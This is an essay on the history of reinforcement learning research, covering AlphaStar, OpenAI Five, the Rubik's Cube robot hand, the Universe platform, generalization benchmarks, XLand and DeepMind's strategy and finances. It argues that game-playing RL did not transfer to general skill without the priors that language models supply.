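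Many strategies in StarCraft II pay off only when complete. An agent that fights well on the ground will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them, so reward pushes it back to what it already does well. It would have to take thousands of correct steps by chance to discover that aircraft were worth building. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) stated that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with a league.

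This is evidence against the sufficiency claim at the scale DeepMind could manage, but it is inconclusive. The comparison used short training runs, and OpenAI Five showed that a detailed reward could replace human games in a task of similar difficulty. DeepMind had also removed human games from AlphaGo's training a year and a half after the match with Lee Sedol. Still, AlphaStar, one of the most ambitious RL projects of the decade, depended on human data throughout its training.

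### The robot hand

OpenAI also used PPO for its robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the control policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on a real five-fingered hand. A policy trained in one simulation tends to rely on details of that simulation that are slightly wrong. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which means training in many simulations that vary in properties such as friction, weight and delay, in the hope that reality will fall within the range. Someone has to choose the ranges, and the policy fails on the real robot if they are too narrow and may never learn if they are too wide.

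Automatic domain randomization adjusts the ranges during training. It begins with a single simulation, matched as closely as possible to the real hand. From time to time the program sets one setting, for example gravity, to the highest value in its current range, draws all the other settings at random, and records how well the policy does. If the average result after enough trials is above an upper threshold, the program extends the range a little, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program shrinks the range. It does the same for the bottom of the range and for every other setting. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth, and the width of the cube varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

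Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Akkaya and colleagues then tested each policy ten times on the real hand. A full scramble, which is about as hard as the puzzle gets, required 43 successful moves in a row (26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube). The half scramble required 22 moves.

| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
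| Ranges set by hand, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months at larger scale | Sensors in the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, best policy | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The 20% figure represents two successes in ten trials. The trend is clearer on an easier task, turning a plain block to a requested position. Each trial allowed up to 50 correct turns. On the real robot, a policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 2.7 turns. One trained for the same time with automatically set ranges averaged 13.3, and the largest version averaged 32.

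The network learned how to turn the cube's faces, but an existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out which faces to turn. Akkaya and colleagues said so in the paper and described the problem as one of sensing and control. Critics, including Marcus, objected that the paper's title could give the impression that the network had learned to solve the puzzle. Computers can easily work out the moves, so the achievement was in carrying them out physically. Anyone who counted the hand as an example of learned reasoning was crediting reinforcement learning with work done by conventional software.

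Because each simulation behaved differently, the network learned to infer the properties of the hand and cube during a trial, which its designers had not programmed it to do. In simulated tests, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then declined as the network adjusted. This is a modest form of general skill, and it came from widening the environment step by step, in line with the order claim. However, all the variations were versions of one task, and the designers had chosen what would vary.

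### How much of the improvement came from scale

OpenAI concluded from Dota 2 that it had needed more computing power rather than the better algorithms it had expected to need. OpenAI Five lost at the game's main tournament in August 2018, and its developers attributed its later victories to eight times as much training compute. The April 2019 version beat the August 2018 version in 99.9% of games, though the test used the newer edition of the game, which favoured the later version.

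Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a more dramatic account in May 2026 while testifying in the trial between Musk and OpenAI. His second day of testimony was May 5 (Bloomberg Law, *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI*, 2026). Lopatto (2026), in live coverage for The Verge, quotes him saying that the first Dota bot ran on 16 CPU cores, the basic units of an ordinary processor. He said the team doubled the number of cores each week, the bot became twice as good each time, and they kept going, "thinking this would peter out, but it never did". By June 2018 OpenAI Five was using 128,000 cores, about 13 doublings from the original 16.

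Brockman was recalling events from about nine years earlier, and "twice as good" has no obvious meaning for a game-playing program. In the measurements that Berner and colleagues published, making each batch eight times larger early in training let the program reach a given rating about 2.5 times sooner. Each update used eight times as much computation, so reaching that rating took roughly three times as much in total. More hardware saved time, but with diminishing returns. Berner and colleagues suspected that larger batches would help more later in training, when the game became harder to learn from, but they did not test this.

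OpenAI kept changing the game, the observations and the network during the ten-month run, using a set of techniques called surgery to carry over what the program had learned. In late August 2018, it enlarged the network from about 44 million to 157 million parameters. After beating OG, the world champions, the team trained a new program, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a fifth as much as the original. It won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. This result required both scale and knowledge of how to set up the task, and OpenAI had used most of its compute to gain that knowledge.

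Training on experience that was only a few minutes out of date also slowed progress considerably, and using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning. OpenAI therefore aimed to use each piece about once, giving up much of the reuse that PPO was designed to allow. It could do this because the simulator kept producing new games.

### The wider case for computing power

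Two short essays drew a general argument from results like these. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, would have produced about a sevenfold increase. The chart ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a reinforcement learning system, at the top of the trend.

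The trend did not continue at that pace. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. The chart also measured only the compute used for training, not the resulting capabilities, so it could not show that another 300,000-fold increase would produce AGI.

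In *The Bitter Lesson*, published a month before the match against OG, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers build in human knowledge because it helps with the computers they have, he wrote, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-crafted ones. About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in a reply, *A Better Lesson*, that many newcomers to the field shared this view, preferring large learning networks and massive computing power to specially designed structures.

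Dota 2 fits Sutton's argument fairly well, since a standard algorithm did what researchers had expected to require a new one. AlphaStar fits it less well because it learned partly from human games. But the argument does not favour reinforcement learning over other general methods. A network that learns to predict text can also make use of more computing power, so someone who fully accepted Sutton's argument had no particular reason to expect AGI to come from learning by reward.

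### Getting better at one game

OpenAI Five's rating rose with training because OpenAI was training it to win at Dota 2. This shows that more computing power can make reinforcement learning much better at a fixed task with a fast simulator and a clear reward. The claim that more computing power would lead to AGI also depends on it making agents better at things they have not practised.

Berner and colleagues extended their result cautiously. They conjectured that their methods "can solve any zero-sum two-team continuous environment" that a laboratory can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. This is an ambitious claim about games, but almost no paid work fits the description. Even so, the conclusion that scale was what mattered influenced OpenAI's funding and structure.

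Even small extensions within Dota 2 could be difficult. OpenAI found little slowdown in training when it went from 5 heroes to 18, and expected the same when it added more. But when it trained with up to 25, the system's play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks, and was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match. OpenAI did not have time to find out why. More training might have been enough, but the full game has 117 heroes.

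The program could also play on a team with people, although OpenAI had trained it only alongside copies of itself. The human players reported that their computer teammates supported them. This was an encouraging surprise, though OpenAI called the ability rudimentary and the game was still Dota 2.

The robot hand project took mostly engineering from the Dota 2 project. Both used PPO and the same software for running it across thousands of machines. The hand's network used nothing that OpenAI Five had learned about the game and had to learn its task from scratch, with thousands of years of new experience.

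## Why skill at games did not become general skill

The order claim depends on transfer, which means using what an agent learned in one task to do better in another. If a laboratory starts with games and widens its agents' environments step by step, each step has to make the next one easier. Otherwise the laboratory only accumulates agents that are each good at one task. What OpenAI Five learned did not help the robot hand learn, but OpenAI had not designed either system for transfer. It had tried directly to achieve transfer in 2016, with a project called Universe.

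### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI's Universe platform let an agent use a computer the way a person does. The agent received the picture on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements, so any program that ran on a remote desktop could serve as an RL environment. OpenAI's goal, stated in *Universe* (2016), was a single agent that would use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which would be "a major step towards general intelligence". OpenAI pointed out that AlphaGo could beat a champion at Go but could not play another board game just by being told how it works, and attributed this partly to the habit of training every agent from scratch.

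Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply experience from many domains to a new problem, perhaps in robotics or language. Jack Clark, who worked on the launch, wrote in *Issue 19* (2016) of the newsletter Import AI that the effort put into Universe suggested that competition in AI was shifting to environments and computation, and that fixed datasets would matter less. Within a few years, however, the most general AI systems were being trained on fixed collections of text.

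The first release of OpenAI's Universe included 1,000 Flash games, small games that run in a web browser, but only 100 of them had a reward. On the Atari, a program can read the score from the console's memory. Flash games all store their scores differently, so OpenAI trained a separate neural network to read the number off the screen. This worked only for games that displayed a score. An agent with a screen, keyboard and mouse can use almost any software, but programs such as spreadsheets and email have no score to use as a reward.

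The part of Universe closest to office work was World of Bits, which Andrej Karpathy worked on. The paper *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) explained that game environments lacked the realism of tasks built on things people had made for their own use. Universe launched with 80 small web tasks, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. OpenAI had also begun work on larger tasks using saved copies of real websites. In one, the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it on a booking site.

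OpenAI's main published measurement was on Pong, one of the easiest Atari games. The agent played over a remote connection at four times the normal speed, with varying delays. After an hour of training it scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same version scored −11. This showed that RL could cope with the delays, but it did not test whether the skill transferred. RL also worked on several racing games. On some of the browser tasks, the agents could not find the reward by exploring, so OpenAI solved these by training agents to imitate recordings of people.

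OpenAI promised a transfer benchmark within weeks, but Universe never produced the general agent it was built for. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led its RL research, said in a 2025 interview that this was because the system was unwieldy and models trained jointly on many environments did not generalize, according to TeamDay's notes on the interview (*John Schulman*).

### The wait for a first reward

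Suppose a browser task requires ten correct choices in a row, with 20 options each time, and gives a reward only at the end. An agent choosing at random would succeed once in 20¹⁰ (about 10¹³) tries. At 1,000 tries a second, its first success would take about 325 years on average.

Universe was much slower than that, because its programs ran in real time. In one setup, an OpenAI agent controlled 32 copies of a game at five frames a second. If each try took ten frames, the agent would make 16 tries a second and need about 20,000 years to succeed. A real task may have several routes to success, which would shorten that time, but an agent that works from the screen has far more than 20 options. Universe's screens were 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high, so a random click would hit a button of 100 by 30 pixels about once in 262 clicks.

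Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, described the same problem in tasks such as booking flights, where one mistake can ruin the whole sequence. To solve it, they took a rough outline from each human demonstration, such as "click a text box, then type something", and let the agent explore only actions that fitted it. If an outline reduced the 20 options in the example to four, the expected wait at 1,000 tries a second would fall from 325 years to about 17 minutes.

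Reinforcement learning (RL) could learn some web tasks from scratch, without human demonstrations, though on a small scale. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) reports a deep Q-learning agent that reached a 100% success rate on several difficult World of Bits tasks. The tests included forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions. But the agent's designers had to arrange its training so that it learned simpler instructions before harder ones, and it learned to follow instructions only on a benchmark's web pages, which is far from using a computer in general.

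### New levels of a familiar game

Universe had aimed at transfer between any two tasks on a computer. Other researchers tested much smaller changes, and deep RL agents had trouble with those too.

DQN had scored more than five times as high as an expert human at Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the standard game and then tested them on versions that added a wall in the middle of the screen, moved the paddle, or required the player to juggle several balls. The objects still moved as before and the rewards came from the same sources, so a person would adapt easily. Agents trained with A3C, then a leading deep RL method, did much worse than the researchers' own system, which had no extra practice on the new versions.

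Kansky and colleagues' system learned local rules of cause and effect, for example that a ball touching a brick removes the brick and earns a reward. It then planned backwards from the reward. Such rules still hold when the paddle is moved up the screen, but a policy that has only learned which button to press for each picture may be useless. They also compared their system with Progressive Networks, which freeze a trained network and connect a new one to it for each new task. Progressive Networks need training on each new task, and their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks.

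The comparison is better evidence of a weakness in deep RL than of a general solution to it. Kansky and colleagues assumed that a vision system had already found and tracked the objects, and their learning method worked only if the same situation always led to the same result. Few environments outside simple games meet both conditions.

Another remedy was to give agents more variety in training. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen and colleagues (2018) found that agents trained on a fixed set of levels in simple arcade games overfit, meaning they became too specialized to those levels. Using a program to generate new levels during training helped. But the agents could then overfit to the kind of level the program produced, and their performance on human-designed levels depended on which generator was used in training.

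Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many different levels an agent had to train on to play new ones well. At OpenAI they built CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. A program could generate as many levels as they wanted. They trained eight agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million steps before they tested it on levels it had never seen, and they ran the experiment five times.

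Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent, trained on about two million levels, did best on the tests. By comparison, a person who has finished ten levels of a game can usually make a reasonable attempt at the eleventh.

A larger network narrowed the gap, as did image-recognition techniques such as covering random patches of the picture during training. Making some of the agent's actions random narrowed it even more. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that deep RL researchers had rarely used the image-recognition techniques because they normally trained and tested agents on the same levels, and so did not see the gap. Most of the famous Atari scores came from tests of this kind.

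CoinRun might not have been representative, so OpenAI followed it with Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 200 million steps and then played new levels. The agents overfit heavily in most games. In some, the gap between their scores on training levels and new levels was small, but only because they played badly on both.

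These experiments partly support the order claim, since agents generalized better when their environments were more varied. But the amount of variety they needed is worrying. If an agent needs thousands of versions of a game whose coin is always in the same place, someone may also have to build thousands of versions of invoicing for it to learn that task.

### XLand

The strongest reply was DeepMind's 2021 paper *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generated both the landscape and the rules of each game. Part of each agent's input was its goal, a combination of simple relations such as holding one object or keeping another player in sight. The training program kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents, and each generation learned partly from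 the one before.

By the fifth generation, each agent had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds over the course of 200 billion steps. DeepMind then tested the agents on generated tasks held out of training. They earned at least some reward on all but a handful, which were impossible even for people. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an outside account of the work, stresses the complexity of some of the unfamiliar games, which included forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. DeepMind also found that half an hour of extra training let the agents adapt to some difficult new tasks that agents starting from scratch couldn't learn at all.

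XLand produced the kind of transfer that Universe was meant to produce, and DeepMind achieved it by widening the environment step by step. Of these experiments, it provides the best evidence for the order claim. But every task in XLand had the same physics, the same few kinds of object and the same small vocabulary of goals. An agent could become excellent at all of them without learning to read or learning what an airline ticket is. XLand would have had to grow enormously before practice in it helped with booking a flight, and it is not obvious how a program could have generated the missing parts without human data.

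### Skill bought with practice

Alex Irpan, a Google robotics researcher, had collected many of these complaints in a February 2018 blog post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. When people asked whether RL could solve their problem, Irpan said no, and estimated that this answer was right at least 70% of the time. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach typical human scores on Atari games, which most people pick up in minutes. Results were also unreliable. On a simple pendulum-balancing task, three of Irpan's ten training runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random numbers.

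Irpan observed that RL lets an agent overfit freely to one environment, which raises its score there but makes it less likely to do well in others. The post was less hostile than its title, and Irpan meant the "yet" in that title. Irpan expected agents to improve if they could start with useful knowledge, as image-recognition systems did when they reused a network trained on a large collection of photographs. RL had no such starting point, and although Universe was meant to encourage one, Irpan had heard that it was too difficult and that not much had come of it.

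François Chollet, another Google researcher, turned the complaint about practice into a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce as much of it as necessary with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 after about 45,000 years of practice, which shows great skill but gives little idea of how well it would play a game it had practiced for an afternoon.

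Slow learning is a bigger problem for the way laboratories reported their results than for Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Their formula includes the reward an agent earns while it is still learning, so a slow learner scores lower. Published game scores usually came from the end of training, so they didn't show how much practice the agent had needed.

A supporter of RL could accept Chollet's definition without being troubled by it, because AGI in the usual sense has to match what people can do, not how quickly they learn it. If a laboratory could simulate every important task, skill gained through extensive training might be enough. OpenAI's experience with Universe suggests that this would be hard, since it could extract rewards from only a tenth of the platform's Flash games. The argument also applies to language models, which get much of their skill from the text they were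 trained on.

### LeCun's cake

In December 2016, the same week that OpenAI launched Universe, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in a talk at the field's main conference. Unsupervised learning was most of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. LeCun supported the comparison with estimates of how much information each kind of learning gets from a training example.

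| Part of the cake | Kind of learning | What the system has to predict | Information per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | Reinforcement | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some examples |
| Icing | Supervised | A label or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Cake | Unsupervised | Any hidden part of the input, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits |

The lower figure for supervised learning comes from a label chosen from 1,000 equally likely categories, which carries about 10 bits. A large network has millions of parameters to set, so it needs a huge number of games if it learns only from whether it won or lost. A single video clip gives it a great deal to learn from.

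The estimates measure how much information a system receives, not how useful it is. Most of the bits in a video describe details like the exact movement of leaves, while a reward concerns something the designer cares about. RL researchers could also get more from each game, as AlphaZero did by using search results as a target for every move. In a fast simulator, they could make up for a weak signal by playing many more games. Neither method was available for booking flights in real time.

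LeCun was right about the order, since the systems that became most general learned first by prediction and then by reward. But his numbers fit language models less well than people sometimes suppose. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits, so a page of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 16,000, which is closer to his figure for supervised learning (the icing) than to his figure for unsupervised learning (the cake). LeCun was thinking mainly of systems that learn how the world works from video, and he later became a prominent critic of the idea that language models lead to human-level intelligence.

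### The missing prior

A related explanation for Universe's failure is that the agent lacked a useful prior, the researchers' term for what an agent knows before it starts training. Someone who sees a form with boxes marked "From" and "To" and a button marked "Search" already knows roughly what to do, even if the website is new. Suppose that, in the task with ten choices, prior knowledge gives the agent an even chance of choosing correctly each time. It then succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries, or about once a second at the earlier speed, which gives RL some successes to strengthen.

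Shunyu Yao, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on language-model agents for years, centred the 2025 essay *The Second Half* on this question. Yao divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. Researchers long concentrated on the algorithm and treated the other two as fixed or minimal. OpenAI's early plan was to work on the environment too, by turning the internet and the computer into a game and solving it with a clever algorithm. Yao thinks the plan was good, and it led to successes on Dota 2 and the robot hand. But OpenAI never came close to solving general computer use, and agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another. Pretraining on text later supplied the priors these agents lacked.

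Yao's experience suggests that a text-trained network was not enough by itself. After the language model GPT-2 appeared in 2019, Yao used it to build an agent for text adventure games. The agent still needed millions of steps of RL to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not carry over to others. Yao thinks people do better because they reason about a new game as well as bringing facts to it. An agent that can write out its thoughts before acting can use general knowledge in situations its training never covered. On this account, an agent needs both prior knowledge and reasoning, and the choice of RL algorithm matters less than researchers had assumed.

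Karpathy reached a similar view from working on the Universe project. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he said that an agent that presses keys and clicks at random in search of a reward will use vast amounts of computing power and never begin to learn, because the reward is too sparse. It lacked a pretrained network's ability to represent what it was looking at. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks the language models had to come first.

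The diagnosis explains why demonstrations helped so much on the browser tasks, since imitation is another way to give an agent a sensible starting point. It also explains why XLand's agents could transfer to new tasks within XLand, where earlier training had given them the relevant knowledge. It is less clear how much of the prior had to come from language. *Learning to Navigate the Web* made substantial progress with a carefully ordered series of exercises, and nobody in 2016 could test the question by putting a strong language model into Universe, because none existed.

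### A wrong goal or a wrong order

Karpathy called the whole period of RL on games "a bit of a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He remembers everyone working on games for two to four years. He had always doubted that games would lead to AGI and wanted something more like an accountant, which could do knowledge work in the real digital world. He seems to be saying that OpenAI chose the wrong goal.

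But Karpathy's own project, World of Bits, had the goal he preferred, and it stalled too. It replaced games with forms and booking sites, and its agents ran into the same sparse rewards. Karpathy now describes it as so early that OpenAI "shouldn't have been working on that". The web agents seem to have done worse than the game-playing agents, because games provide a score and beginners can often earn some points. This suggests that choosing games was not the main mistake.

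Schulman was kinder to Universe. According to TeamDay's notes, he considers it a deeply correct idea that came perhaps a decade too early, and adds that it may be normal for a research project to end up off the main line of progress. Yao also approves of the plan but criticizes what it left out. All three object to training one agent by reward across a wide range of computer tasks before anyone had a network with broad knowledge to start from, not to the aim itself, so they are mainly criticizing the order claim.

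All three had worked at OpenAI, and all gave their verdicts after language models had succeeded. It is also easy to call an idea "too early" once it has come back. There is at least independent evidence that this one did come back. One of the creators of WebShop, a simulated shopping site for testing language agents, named the earlier platform as a core inspiration in notes on *World of Bits* (2022). Companies are again building large collections of RL environments, now for language models, and Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes one firm's platform for sharing them.

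Not everyone accepts that the language model had to come first. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game Doom, founded Keen Technologies, a research company that works with Sutton. He set out to avoid language models because they "can know everything without learning anything", according to the company's slides, *Research Directions*. He wanted agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience in games and virtual environments. The failure of Universe doesn't refute this programme, since Universe tested only the methods and computing power of 2016. But anyone who tries again without pretraining still has to explain how the agent will find its first reward on a booking site.

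Models trained with RL still need practice on the right tasks, even when they start as language models. In December 2025, Ashvin Nair, a former OpenAI researcher now at the coding company Cursor, told Latent Space that Cursor aims to include the whole process of software engineering in its model's RL training, including reading logs and debugging, so that the model has practised each part of the job before doing it for users.

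## What DeepMind staked on reinforcement learning

DeepMind committed to agents that learn by acting years before anyone tested whether their skills would carry over to new tasks. Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), reports that Hassabis's original business plan called the idea that language is intelligence expressed "mistaken yet highly influential". Hassabis thought language was a system of symbols that could not make a machine intelligent by itself. He believed a machine would have to experience the world to understand it, through a robot's body or in a simulation like a game. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also spoke to rivals such as Sutskever, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow.

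This comes close to the order claim's plan of building agents first, but it is about experience rather than reward, because an agent could explore a simulation and learn mainly by predicting what happens next. The founders' interest in reward came from elsewhere. Legg had helped define intelligence in terms of it, and Hassabis had a doctorate in neuroscience, the field that had found a reinforcement learning signal in dopamine cells. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, an interview with Ferriss, Mallaby traces the company's founding to a talk Legg gave in 2009. Legg's forecasts that year relied on faster computers, deep networks and an understanding of RL in the brain, which is roughly the combination DeepMind set out to build. But the company hired for more than RL. In UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby lists neuroscientists, physicists, engineers and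 specialists in probability among the early staff.

### Investors and the sale to Google

The early investors seem to have been interested for other reasons. David Gammon, a financier who nearly backed the company, thought of AGI as a search for "God's algorithm". Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, invested in 2010 partly because AI was an unfashionable bet, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. By late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he stopped investing.

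By then, Hassabis was spending half his time raising money in California, and hated it, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind takes on billion-dollar debt and loses $572 million*. That was about $650 million at the time, well above the $500 million reported in AI Book Review's *Book Review*. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who already owned a small stake, also tried to buy DeepMind, and later helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to it.

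The LessWrong reviewer believes that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, but adds that Mallaby says little about why Musk's bid failed. The explanation fits DeepMind's later use of 5,000 Google chips at once to generate AlphaZero's practice games. But any laboratory that expected to train large neural networks would have wanted that compute, so the sale is weak evidence that DeepMind was committed to RL in particular.

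### Specialists and simulated worlds

DeepMind's hiring is better evidence of its commitment to reinforcement learning. David Silver had been Hassabis's classmate at Cambridge and a programmer at his games studio, Elixir, before taking a doctorate in AI. DeepMind recruited him as an RL expert when it was working on Atari games, and he went on to lead the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In 2017 DeepMind opened its first research office abroad in Edmonton, where Sutton's university is, with Sutton as one of the office's leaders. It would have had little reason to choose Edmonton without a special interest in RL.

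DeepMind's decision to start with games is harder to interpret. Games suited RL, but Hassabis had also been a junior chess champion and had designed video games since his teens, so he might have started with them even if he had preferred another learning method.

A less famous project, Gaia, followed more directly from the belief that reinforcement learning would lead to general intelligence. Mallaby told UX Magazine that around 2017 DeepMind's researchers began to worry that their simulated worlds were too regular, full of flat floors and right angles. Human intelligence had evolved in nature, where no two leaves are alike, so the researchers built a simulated natural landscape in which RL agents would learn to pick apples or find a path through a wood. They imagined a wall-sized screen in their new London offices showing what the agents were doing.

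Gaia failed. Mallaby explains that the computing power of 2017 was insufficient, and that an agent might make ten million attempts without discovering how to pick an apple. This was the sparse-reward problem again. The sufficiency claim depends on rich environments, but the richness DeepMind built into Gaia made the problem worse and prevented the agents from learning.

### The cost

DeepMind grew fast after AlphaGo, according to its accounts. The staff cost figures come from eFinancialCareers (2019), BNN Bloomberg and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*.

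| Year | Staff costs | Loss | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £200m | £302m | 700 in late 2017 |
| 2018 | £398m | £470m | 838 on LinkedIn in 2019 |
| 2019 | £468m | about £480m ($649m) | about 1,000 in late 2020 |

DeepMind's staff cost £105 million in 2016. By 2018 the average cost per employee was roughly half a million pounds, including pensions and travel. Revenue rose from £54.4 million in 2017 to £102.8 million in 2018. Some of it came from helping Google with tasks such as cooling its data centres, according to Business Insider.

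Google covered the difference. At the end of 2018 DeepMind owed £1.04 billion due within a year, including £883 million to its parent company. DeepMind's next accounts showed that a Google subsidiary had waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest, as AIwire (2020) reported.

These figures cover the whole company, which also worked on health care, speech and protein structure, so they give only an upper limit on what DeepMind spent on RL.

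### Marcus's criticism and AlphaFold

In August 2019 Gary Marcus cited DeepMind's losses in *Wired* to argue that the company had put too much into deep RL. According to *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Marcus allowed that the losses could count as investment in research, but thought the lack of a payoff suggested that deep RL was a dead end. He argued that it had not brought AGI or self-driving cars much closer, and that it had diverted money from more promising approaches, such as those based on cognitive science.

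Some replies defended Google's finances more than RL. One person on social media agreed that deep RL was brittle and struggled beyond toy problems, but pointed out that DeepMind cost Google about 1% of its profit and attracted talent. Others said Marcus had ignored DeepMind's other successes, including its early work on protein folding. Their argument became much stronger in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Hassabis later shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold.

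AlphaFold's training involved no RL. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence. Biologists had determined fewer than 200,000 shapes, but they had read vast numbers of sequences, including many versions of the same protein from related species. If two distant parts of the chain touch when it folds, a mutation in one often goes with a matching change in the other, so comparing the versions gives clues to the shape. DeepMind trained a network related to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to use these clues. The network learned mainly from the known shapes, which served as correct answers, though it also learned to fill in hidden pieces of sequences. AI Book Review's description of the method as unsupervised learning is therefore only partly right.

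Mallaby connects AlphaFold with AlphaGo in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 655* (2026), pointing out that both systems had to deal with an almost endless number of possibilities. Their solutions differ, though, because AlphaFold never acts in an environment or earns a reward.

AlphaFold is a good answer to the charge that DeepMind wasted Google's money. It was one of the most useful scientific tools of the period, and DeepMind built it with the same ambitions and many of the same people as its RL work. But it is not evidence for deep RL, because DeepMind used a different method to succeed with proteins. Marcus was right that RL on games was not leading directly to AGI. He expected cognitive science to do better, but the next big advance came from training larger neural networks on more text.

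### Why DeepMind did not build GPT-3

OpenAI introduced its first GPT language model in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. According to Mallaby, Hassabis thought they were a dead end and changed his mind only when GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

Hassabis gives two reasons for this in *The Infinity Machine*. One was what he calls the grounding problem. A database from the 1990s might record that a dog has legs, but the system could not connect the word "legs" with the legs in a picture. He used to think that someone could learn a lot by reading all of Wikipedia, but probably not what it feels like to pick up a glass. "That was the first thing I misjudged," he told Mallaby. Language turned out to be more grounded than he had thought, partly because people who have experienced the world give the models feedback.

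In 2020 GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, so feedback can't be what changed his mind that year. Mallaby also gives a better explanation: people who live in the physical world had described it in such detail that a network could learn a good deal about it from their writing.

Hassabis had also overestimated the variety of human life. He would once have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour would take something like 10⁵⁰ bits of information, but the internet's roughly 14 trillion words, or about 10¹³, seem to be enough to cover most of it. These numbers are loose, but they show why he expected text to fall far short. He objected to learning from data only because he thought there would never be enough of it, whereas an agent in a simulation could keep producing more.

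In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written shortly after GPT-3 came out, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asked why DeepMind had not built GPT-3 first, and concluded that DeepMind and OpenAI had different theories of intelligence. OpenAI was betting on a strong scaling hypothesis, that simple networks become more intelligent as they grow, provided they have enough varied data. DeepMind held a weaker version, and its researchers expected to recreate the abilities of a mammal's brain one at a time, inventing an algorithm for each and scaling up those that worked. Gwern's example of this approach is Agent57, which has separate mechanisms for novelty, memory and choosing between policies. Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, was in Gwern's view too practical to pay for an experiment as speculative as GPT-3.

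Gwern was inferring all this from outside DeepMind, but one of the essay's figures supports it. OpenAI had used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train GPT-3, only twice what it estimated DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. DeepMind could therefore have afforded to train a very large language model before 2020. It had spent comparable amounts on Go because it believed in the project.

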